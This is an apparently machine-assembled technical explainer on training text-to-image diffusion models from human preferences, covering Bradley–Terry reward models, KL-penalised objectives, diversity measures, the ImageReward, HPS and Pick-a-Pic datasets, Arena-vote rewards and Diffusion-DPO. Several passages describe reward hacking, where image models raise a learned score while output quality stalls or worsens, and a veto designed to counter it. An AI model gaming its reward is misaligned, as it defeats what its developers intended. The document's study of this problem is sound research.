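# Aligning text-to-image models with reward feedback: bias, diversity and the limits of pairwise preferences

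## How image models are trained on preferences

A text-to-image model is a neural network that generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of captioned images. The collection includes good and bad images, and the model learns to produce both, so developers commonly add a second stage of training. People choose the better of two images generated from the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give an image and its prompt a score meant to predict human preference. Developers then train the image model further to produce images with higher scores.

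Training on preferences raises preference scores, but it can also make the images for a given prompt look alike. Features that the raters or the reward model happen to favour, such as glossy surfaces or one type of face, can spread through everything the model draws. Raters who only choose between two images have no good way to object to such faults, because the faults lie in the pattern across many images. For example, a model might produce a thousand portraits of doctors without including a woman, even though nothing is wrong with any one portrait of a male doctor.

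### From noise to image

Most image models discussed here are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe its standard form. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

$\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. Ho and his co-authors used 1,000 steps, and on their schedule the original picture contributes less than one per cent of the final mixture. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and is trained to predict the noise with the smallest squared error. Generation runs the steps in reverse, starting from pure noise. Each step removes some of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise, until a clean image remains. Each step is therefore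 a random draw from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network computes.

Text-to-image systems usually obtain a numerical encoding $c$ of the prompt from a pretrained text model and give it to the denoising network along with the noisy image $x_t$. To make images match their condition more closely, Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the condition at random during training, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with and without it. At generation they combined the two predictions as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)$. A larger $w$ improves individual images but reduces their variety. Their experiments used image categories rather than written prompts, but text-to-image models adopted the technique. Some of the sameness in generated pictures is therefore present before any reward training, and a comparison of variety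 before and after preference tuning is fair only at the same $w$.

Newer systems often use a variant of diffusion called rectified flow, which joins an image $x_0$ and noise $\epsilon$ by a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$. The network predicts the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x_0$, and a numerical solver follows the predicted velocities from noise back to an image. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 training formulations for Stable Diffusion 3. Rectified flow ranked first when training concentrated on intermediate noise levels, but the plain version ranked near the middle, behind an older formulation that predicts noise. Stable Diffusion 3, like many other models, works on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels. *ConceptAttention* (2025) classes the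 FLUX models as rectified-flow models too. According to *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), rectified flow and ordinary diffusion share one denoising principle and differ mainly in what the network predicts, how noise is added and how training weights the steps.

Preference training is supposed to make good images more probable. The awkward part is that nobody can readily compute how probable a given image is. The same finished picture can emerge from countless different noisy sequences, and its probability is the total over all of them:

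$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

The probability of any single sequence is easy to compute because it is a product of Gaussian terms, one for each step. The integral over every possible sequence is intractable, according to the survey *Diffusion Models in Vision* (2022), so Ho and colleagues trained on a bound. Language models avoid this problem because they write one word fragment at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its fragments.

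Deterministic solvers also complicate preference training because the starting noise fully determines the image. *D2PO* (2026) points out that the likelihood of an image given its starting noise is therefore degenerate, which leaves direct preference training with nothing to differentiate. Methods that rely on the probabilities of individual denoising steps have to add some randomness back, and other methods use a proxy for the image's probability.

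### From choices to scores

Almost every method in this field turns choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each image has a score $r$ for its prompt and that the chance of image A beating image B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A\succ B\mid c)=\frac{e^{r(c,A)}}{e^{r(c,A)}+e^{r(c,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(c,A)-r(c,B))}}$$

If image A has a score of 2 and image B has a score of 1, A should win with probability $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that training should arrive at. So if one image gets a reward of 12 on one prompt and another gets 2 on a different prompt, we can't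 tell from those rewards alone which image is better.

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so unlikely choices change the scores more.

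A 73 per cent win rate for image A over image B can come from raters who all waver between the two, or from a population in which 73 per cent firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The formula treats both cases the same, and the minority's preference only makes the gap between the two scores somewhat smaller. The score also depends on the image alone, so the fifth near-copy of a picture gets the same score as the first.

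### Reward minus a penalty for drift

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to make it as large as possible. Pursued without restraint, this tends to produce reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the thing it stands for stays put or gets worse. The usual remedy is to keep the trained model close to the reference model, that is, the image model before preference training. For a given prompt the objective is

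$$\max_{p}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[r(c,x)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution of images has moved from the old one, and is zero only when the two are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. In their work on language models, Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety by preventing a collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

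The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}-\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right]=\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Let $Z(c)$ be its total over all images, and define

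$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)-\log Z(c)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $p=p^*$. So under the best model for this objective, each image's probability is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) write out the same solution for image models in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*.

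A hypothetical example shows how strongly the exponential can amplify a small preference. Suppose a reference model draws a prompt in four styles equally often, and raters prefer one style to each of the others 55 per cent of the time, a score gap of 0.2. With β at 1, the favoured style rises from 25 to 29 per cent of the images. With β at 0.1, it rises to 71 per cent. This happens without any reward hacking and with a reward model that captures the raters' taste correctly, because optimising the objective itself turns a mild preference into a dominant style.

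The same arithmetic applies to social skew. Suppose a reference model draws doctors as men nine times out of ten. If the reward scores images of men and women equally, the optimum is still nine out of ten, because the penalty preserves the reference model's imbalances along with the rest of its behaviour. If the reward scores images of men higher by the same gap of 0.2, then at β = 0.1 the share of men rises above 98 per cent.

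Real training only approximates this optimum, because it stops early and the network may be unable to represent $p^*$ exactly. The KL term also contains the image's probability, which is intractable to compute. Wu and colleagues instead penalise the divergence between whole denoising sequences, which is an upper bound on the divergence between the finished images.

Developers train image models on preferences in three main ways. Policy-gradient methods such as DDPO treat each denoising step as a decision and raise the probability of the steps that led to high-reward images. Backpropagation methods such as ReFL and DRaFT compute how the reward would change with each pixel and propagate that gradient back through the denoising network. Direct methods such as Diffusion-DPO train the image model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

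The choice of training method affects diversity. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score with several methods. ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but prompt fidelity and diversity both dropped sharply. DDPO never reached a comparable score. The paper uses these methods as baselines for its own, which is a reason for some caution about the exact gaps, but it is plausible that a precise gradient finds the narrow peak of a reward sooner. Training directly on preference pairs avoids an explicit reward model but still evaluates images individually. *ToPO* (2026) describes each pair as entering the loss through one scalar comparison between two images, using a computable substitute for their likelihoods.

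### Four meanings of "group" feedback

Since the problem lies in sets of images, a natural approach is to collect feedback on groups, but "group feedback" can mean four different procedures. They differ in how they treat, for example, four nearly identical portraits generated from the prompt "a doctor".

A rater can rank the four portraits from best to worst. This ranking holds more information than a single pair, and it is usually modeled with Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. But Plackett–Luce still gives each portrait its own score, and if the rater thinks four near-copies are too alike, the ranking does not record it.

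Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several images from one prompt and scores each by how far its reward lies from the group's average, which serves as a baseline. If the model generates four identical portraits that earn the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the rewards provide no learning signal and the lack of variety is not penalized.

A groupwise judge is a model that receives all four portraits together and returns a score for each. In principle, its scores can reflect repetition within the set if its instructions or training make repetition count. But if the judge takes two points off every portrait because the set is monotonous, the deduction cancels when GRPO subtracts the group average, so it has no effect on training. To affect training, the judge would have to mark the portraits down unequally, for example by penalising only the copies after the first,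 even though all of them contribute equally to the repetition.

In the last procedure, a rater compares two sets of images, such as two sets of four portraits, and chooses the better set. This is set-level feedback in the strict sense, and it lets the rater directly penalise a set whose images are too alike. However, a verdict on a set does not identify which image should change. Small sets are also noisy evidence. A model that draws men nine times out of ten will produce four men in a row about 66 per cent of the time, and a balanced model will do so about 6 per cent of the time, so a single set of four can mislead in either direction.

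### What "diversity" refers to, and how to measure it

Researchers also use "diversity" in at least three senses. The first is the spread of outputs for a single prompt, such as how much the pictures differ when a model is asked for "a doctor" twenty times. Kang and colleagues mean this by diversity collapse. The second is the ability to follow varied prompts. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for it, DivGenBench, with 3,200 prompts that specify what should vary, 800 each for the person's identity, the artistic style, the layout and the tone. A model fails if it answers a request for a minimalist drawing with its usual glossy rendering. The third is the representation of social groups, such as women and men among doctors. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng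 (2022) credit Mitchell and co-authors with reserving "diversity" for this social meaning and using "heterogeneity" for variety in general, but most of the image literature has not adopted these terms.

A model can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Four male doctors in different rooms, poses and light have plenty of spread but no gender balance, while two women and two men photographed against the same grey wall have gender balance but little spread. A model that draws one fixed picture per prompt might still follow all 3,200 instructions. Unlike the other senses, representation also requires a view on what the right proportions are.

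The simplest measure of spread is the mean pairwise distance, which is the average distance between every pair of images in a set. Researchers rarely compare raw pixels, since moving a face slightly to the left would register as a large change. LPIPS instead compares the activations that two images produce inside a pretrained vision network. DreamSim uses image features fitted to human judgements of similarity, which makes it more responsive to content and layout.

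The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng, answers a slightly different question: how many really distinct images does this set contain? The user supplies a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical images and 0 for two unrelated ones. The similarities among $n$ images form an $n\times n$ table $K$. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

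$$VS=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The score runs from 1, when all the images are the same, to $n$, when no two have any similarity. For two completely dissimilar pictures, each appearing twice, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2. The table compares this set with other sets of four, with distance defined as one minus similarity.

| Set of four images | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
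|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one picture | 0 | 1 |
| Three copies and one unrelated picture | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two unrelated pictures, two copies of each | 0.67 | 2 |
| Four pictures, every pair with similarity ½ | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| Four unrelated pictures | 1 | 4 |

The second and fourth rows have the same mean distance, though most people would surely call the fourth set more varied. In an average, one outlier can offset three copies. Friedman and Dieng add that average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as sets grow more diverse, because it approaches its maximum of 1, whereas the Vendi score doubles when the number of distinct types doubles. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a taxonomy of such measures, also classes the Vendi score among those that can be interpreted as an effective number of distinct items.

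The score's usefulness depends on its similarity function. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) computes the score for generated images with SSCD, image features designed to ignore changes in brightness and colour but respond to content and composition. With such features, four copies of a portrait in different lighting count as roughly one image. If the similarity function instead compared only whether people appear to be men or women, the same formula would measure gender representation. Nine men and one woman would score 1.38, and an even split would score 2. Nine women and one man would also score 1.38, so the score would show the size of an imbalance but not its direction.

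None of these numbers measures quality. Four unrelated patches of meaningless imagery can score very well, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi score alongside a quality metric.

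## Reward models built from human comparisons: ImageReward, HPS v2 and Arena votes

A reward model can learn only what its raters could record. For image models, three collections of human choices from 2023 set the pattern. Hired annotators supplied two of them and users of a web app supplied the third, but each was reduced to a single score per image. The collections matter today mainly for their method, because their images come from models long out of date.

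### The datasets of 2023

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) selected 10,000 varied prompts, each with four to nine images, from DiffusionDB, a public database of user-written prompts and the images generated from them. Annotators from a professional data company rated every image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity (for example, whether bodies and objects look right) and harmlessness. They then ranked each prompt's images from best to worst, following written guidance on what to do when the criteria conflicted. In two months, they produced valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which the researchers turned into 136,892 pairs of images, or about 15 per prompt.

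The reward model learned only from the rankings, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each pair. One image may have lost because it left out a requested object, and another because it had a mangled hand. In training, each counts only as the less preferred image in its pair, even though the annotators had already rated alignment and fidelity separately.

For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, 50 to label images and 7 to check the work. None had special training in art. For the training data, one labeller ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images. Each ranking yields six pairs, which makes 645,090 comparisons. For the test data, ten labellers ranked each of 400 groups of nine or ten images. About 15 per cent of the prompts in DiffusionDB named a single artist, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5 per cent contained the word "artstation", so the researchers had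 ChatGPT rewrite the prompts with fewer style words. The resulting reward model is called HPS v2.

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app instead. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again until the user changed the prompt. The version used for training had 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. These users wanted the pictures for themselves, which is an advantage over paid raters guessing at a stranger's intention. But heavy users and popular prompts count for more in such data. Wu and colleagues calculated that prompts repeated more than 50 times made up 34.9 per cent of Pick-a-Pic's examples but only 4.7 per cent of its distinct prompts. Kirstain and colleagues partly corrected for this by giving each example less weight the more often its prompt occurred.

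Their reward model, PickScore, is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that matches images with text. It predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, against 68.0 per cent for human experts and 56.8 per cent for random guessing, which earned partial credit on ties. The paper calls this superhuman, but the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the original user wanted. The researchers also noticed that PickScore often favoured better-looking images than the original CLIP did, sometimes even when they matched the prompt less well.

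### From rankings to a single number

The six pairs from a ranking of four images are enough to rebuild the order, but neither the ranking nor the pairs show how much better one image is than another. A labeller who finds the top image superb and the other three almost indistinguishable enters the same labels as one who finds the four evenly spaced in quality. A Bradley–Terry model can infer the size of a gap from how often one image beats another, but each pair appears only once in the HPS v2 training data, so the fitted gap depends on what the network has learned from other images with similar features. The loss also counts the six labels as separate observations, although they come from one person's judgement on one occasion.

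Each dataset handled ties differently. ImageReward formed no pair from two images that tied, and the labels of HPS v2 allow only a winner and a loser. PickScore kept ties and labelled them half a win for each image. If $\hat p$ is the predicted chance that image A wins, the loss for a tie is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\log\hat p-\tfrac12\log(1-\hat p)$$

Two users who pick opposite images produce the same average loss as two who mark a tie, so even if a dataset keeps ties, the resulting score does not distinguish indifference from disagreement.

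Raters often disagree. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two annotators agreed on 65.3 per cent of pairs on average, and two of the researchers agreed on 71.2 per cent. ImageReward matched the annotations on 65.1 per cent of test pairs, so it predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator did. Agreement also depended on which image models were compared. Wu and colleagues found 93.1 per cent agreement when the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2 per cent when they came from versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion. Most people can spot a bad picture, but as image models improve, more comparisons will presumably be between two good ones, where the choice is more a matter of taste.

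### Two groups of raters, one score

Suppose two groups of people with opposite tastes compare three images for the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk": a glossy photograph, a plain watercolour and a rough woodcut. Group one loves the photograph and dislikes the woodcut, and its scores for the three images are 2, 0 and −2. Group two's scores are −2, 0 and 2. The photograph beats the woodcut 98 per cent of the time within group one and loses to it just as often within group two.

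If the groups are equally large, raters split 50–50 on every pair of images, so the reward model's three fitted scores are identical even though every rater has a strong preference.

If group one makes up 60 per cent of the raters, the photograph beats the woodcut in 59.6 per cent of all votes and the watercolour in 57.6 per cent. The watercolour beats the woodcut in 57.6 per cent. The table shows the best Bradley–Terry fit to these votes. It also shows how often an image model would generate each image if it started with equal shares and reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with β at 0.1.

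| Image | Group one (60%) | Group two (40%) | Fitted score | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy photograph | 2 | −2 | 0.23 | 90% |
| Plain watercolour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Rough woodcut | −2 | 2 | −0.23 | under 1% |

The fitted scores describe a rater who slightly prefers photographs, but neither group contains such a rater. Training magnifies this slight preference until photographs make up nine in ten outputs. The watercolour is nobody's favourite, but it ends up about ten times as common as the woodcut, which 40 per cent of the raters like best.

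The two tastes can be separated only if the dataset records who cast each vote. Pick-a-Pic identifies each voter by an anonymous ID. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these IDs to fit a separate reward for each of the 631 users with the most comparisons, and tests each reward on 50 held-out choices from the same user.

A more common response to disagreement is to filter it out of the data. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair in most of their new dataset, and trained on the pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. To qualify, annotators had to match professional artists' accepted answers on at least 16 of 20 sample pairs. These filters produce clean labels and probably screen out careless raters, but they must also drop many pairs on which careful raters disagree, such as the photograph and the woodcut. They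 also favour annotators whose taste matches the artists'.

HPSv3 does make some room for uncertainty. For each image the network predicts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and treats the score as a random draw from that distribution:

$$P(A\succ B\mid c)=\iint \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}\;\mathcal N(r_A\mid\mu_A,\sigma_A)\,\mathcal N(r_B\mid\mu_B,\sigma_B)\,dr_A\,dr_B$$

A wide spread pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent. But the formula treats the two scores as independent, so it cannot represent the fact that the people who love the photograph are the same people who dislike the woodcut. The new loss also brought only a small practical gain. With the same network, it raised accuracy from 76.3 to 76.9 per cent on the HPSv3 test set and from 70.6 to 72.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic. Most of the improvement over older reward models came from replacing CLIP with a large vision-language model,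 which processes images and text together.

The same experiments show how closely the older scores were tied to their own data. HPS v2's accuracy fell from 83.3 per cent on its own test set to 65.3 per cent on the new one, and ImageReward's fell from 65.1 to 58.6 per cent.

### Recording why an image won

One way to learn the reasons for a preference is to ask annotators for them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, collected 918,315 pairs of images. Three annotators rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail quality, alignment with the prompt and overall quality. The training labels keep only a win, a loss or a tie on each dimension, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 4 against a 3. Before the work began, the researchers disqualified candidates who often disagreed with the majority. They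 then averaged the three annotators' results for each pair.

Their reward model, MPS, takes the dimension as an extra input. It represents "detail quality", for example, with words such as "face", "hands" and "texture", and hides the parts of the prompt that have little to do with them. On detail, MPS predicted the annotators' choices with 85.2 per cent accuracy, against 56.7 for PickScore. Part of that gap arises because PickScore produces a single score, which Zhang and colleagues had to reuse for every dimension. Their ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, is a better guide. Adding the mask that separates the dimensions raised accuracy on detail from 58.8 to 85.2 per cent, but accuracy in predicting which image people preferred overall rose only from 74.1 to 74.2 per cent.

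*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim et al., 2024) tested whether more detailed feedback leads to better reward models. It used about 5,000 images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people for use as a phone background or on a T-shirt or slide, and averaged the ratings into one score. One reward model learned this coarse score directly. The fine-grained models first predicted separate attributes and then combined them into the overall score. They used up to twelve attributes: eight visual qualities, such as distortion, brightness and photorealism, and four kinds of match with the prompt, covering its nouns, verbs, adjectives and relations.

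The coarse model predicted held-out human ratings better and needed fewer labels. The researchers then had the coarse model and a fine-grained one each select images from a fresh batch, and asked people to compare the selections. People preferred the coarse model's choice in 25.6 per cent of judgements and the fine-grained model's in 24.9 per cent, and were unsure in the rest. They were often even less certain about single attributes, and were unsure 62.5 per cent of the time about which image was more captivating and 83.2 per cent of the time about which was more disturbing. An overall judgement took 53 seconds on average, while the extra questions about eight visual attributes took about 186 seconds in total.

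An important weakness of this experiment is that the attribute labels used for training came from AI models rather than from the raters, so the fine-grained reward models learned from guesses at the raters' reasons. Averaging over phone backgrounds, T-shirts and slides also blurred the purpose behind each rating. Collins and colleagues acknowledge both problems and ran a second experiment in which the reasons were known exactly. They defined a "good" image by a fixed decision tree that checked whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. Training on those three attributes did beat training on the final verdict alone. Adding other attributes helped little, and training only on the wrong attributes sharply reduced accuracy. Fine-grained feedback can therefore help, but someone has to know beforehand which attributes drive people's choices.

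### Five million Arena votes

The recent approach is to collect far more votes and add the missing criteria separately. Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 models. The reward model is a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model, but it still outputs a single Bradley–Terry score.

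Ban and colleagues used this score to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image model, by reinforcement learning. They then had another AI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the results with images from the original model. With the Arena score as the only reward, the best checkpoint won 50.7 per cent of the comparisons, no better than a draw. Its win rate on faithfulness to the prompt was below half and kept falling as training went on. They attribute this to using a single score, because a gain in beauty can make up for a missing object and beauty is easier to improve. PickScore had shown the same bias three years earlier, and a much larger number of votes had not removed it.

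They therefore added a reward for requested content. An AI model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, such as whether a requested skull is present and whether it is tiny. A second AI model answered the questions for each generated image, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers. Training with this reward alone gave worse results than no training, because the images lost detail and style. Combining it with the Arena score helped, but the image model began to overdo the requested content. For a prompt that asked for children's toys seen only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

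The researchers next added a penalty for unrequested content, based on a similar checklist of things that should be absent. When they applied it to every prompt, it removed harmless background details. Some prompts leave room for such details. For example, a country road in an Impressionist style could include flowers or a passer-by. The researchers therefore limited the penalty to prompts that an AI classifier had marked as strict. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 89.5 per cent of a sample of 400 prompts.

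The last component targets reward hacking. The researchers went through 205 failures of their best model and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt named another style. They built a detector for each. Let $z$ be an image's preference score after normalisation, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The score used in training is

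$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

The veto reduces a flagged image's positive score to 0 and leaves a negative score unchanged, so 1.5 becomes 0 and −0.5 stays −0.5. A clean image gets no bonus, because a bonus would reward the image model for satisfying the detector rather than the user. When the researchers tried such a bonus, the win rate judged by Gemini was 52.6 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent with the veto.

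The table gives win rates against the untrained model, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and by GPT-5.4. The researchers repeated the experiments with PickScore in place of the Arena score.

| Rewards used in training | Arena score, Gemini | Arena score, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
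| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| With penalty for unrequested content, all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| With the penalty on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| With the hacking veto as well | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% | 62.6% | 62.3% |

With the Arena score, adding the checklist for requested content gave the clearest improvement. The effect of the penalty on strict prompts is harder to assess because with the Arena score it added five points under Gemini and almost nothing under GPT-5.4, while with PickScore the pattern was reversed. The veto did not raise the overall win rate, but it changed which comparisons the model won, with more wins on clean text and faithfulness. That may be why averaging the weights of the models trained with and without it worked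 best. Each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points and comes from a single training run. The researchers also picked the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts they report, so the absolute numbers are probably slightly too high.

Training the reward model on more votes raised the win rate of the recipe without the veto. The win rate was 53.7 per cent with 10,000 pairs, 60.7 per cent with 100,000, 61.1 per cent with 500,000 and 64.2 per cent with the full set.

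Human voters on the Arena leaderboard confirmed the overall gain. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1202 after the full procedure, with a margin of error of about 14 points on each rating. However, none of the added rewards penalises near-copies among the 24 images the model generates for each prompt during training, and the leaderboard's pairwise votes would not reveal them either.

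## Training on pairs and on ranked lists: Diffusion-DPO and its extensions

In reinforcement learning against a reward model, one network repeatedly generates images and another scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither this loop nor the reward model. It trains the image model on recorded choices, each between two images in the original method. Since 2025, several methods have extended DPO to ranked lists or scored groups, on the argument that pairs waste information. Longer lists do hold more information about each image, but they are no better than pairs at representing a preference for variety.

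### From a choice to a comparison of denoising errors

DPO starts from the formula for the best model under the KL-penalised objective, $p^*(x\mid c)=p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}/Z(c)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

So an image's reward depends on how much more often the best model generates it than the reference model does. Rafailov and colleagues used this relation backwards. They put the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ and treated the resulting log ratio as the reward, which researchers now call the implicit reward. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. Write $x^w$ for the image the rater preferred, $x^l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.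 The loss is then

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

These four probabilities are easy to compute for a language model but intractable for an image model. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) replaces each log ratio with a quantity that takes little compute to estimate.

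It begins by defining the reward over whole denoising sequences $x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T$ instead of finished images. The probability of a sequence is a product of one term per step, so its log ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

The starting noise has the same distribution under both models, so its term cancels. The implicit reward of an image is the average of this sum over the sequences by which the model could have reached it. Finding those sequences takes a lot of computation, as *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, so Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image, as in pretraining. This approximation is good only if the model's denoising steps roughly reverse the added noise.

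The sum still has a term for each of perhaps 1,000 steps. It equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step, but that average sits inside the function $-\log\sigma$. Jensen's inequality makes it possible to move the average outside. The function is convex, so its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\mathbb E_t[z_t]\big)\;\le\;\mathbb E_t\big[-\log\sigma(z_t)\big]$$

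For example, if $z_t$ is 0 at one step and 2 at another, the left side is 0.31 and the right side is 0.41. Training minimises the right side, which is an upper bound on the left, and each update needs only one random step per pair.

The last simplification concerns the individual step. Both models describe it by a Gaussian with the same variance, so the log ratio reduces to a difference between two squared distances from the Gaussians' means. Each mean depends on the noise that the network predicts. After averaging over the possible values of $x_{t-1}$, what remains is a comparison of prediction errors:

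$$s_\theta(x_0)=\omega_t\left(\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added and $\omega_t$ is a weight for the step, which in practice is often constant. The value of $s_\theta$ is positive when the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model. With the number of steps absorbed into β, the final loss is

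$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}}=-\,\mathbb E_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[s_\theta(x_0^w)-s_\theta(x_0^l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose the reference model's reconstruction error is 0.100 on the preferred image and 0.110 on the rejected one, and training lowers the first to 0.098 and raises the second to 0.113. With $\omega_t$ at 1, the values of $s_\theta$ are 0.002 and −0.003, a difference of 0.005. If β is 200, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)$, or about 0.31.

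But the loss would also be 0.31 if the trained model's errors were 0.102 and 0.117. The model would then have become worse at both images, but more so at the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two errors widens, so it has no natural stopping point.

In a 2025 paper on implicit user feedback, Wu and colleagues address the same problem without using Jensen's inequality or rejected images. They treat highly ranked images as demonstrations and train the model to distinguish them from images it generates itself, so they need preference data only to identify good examples.

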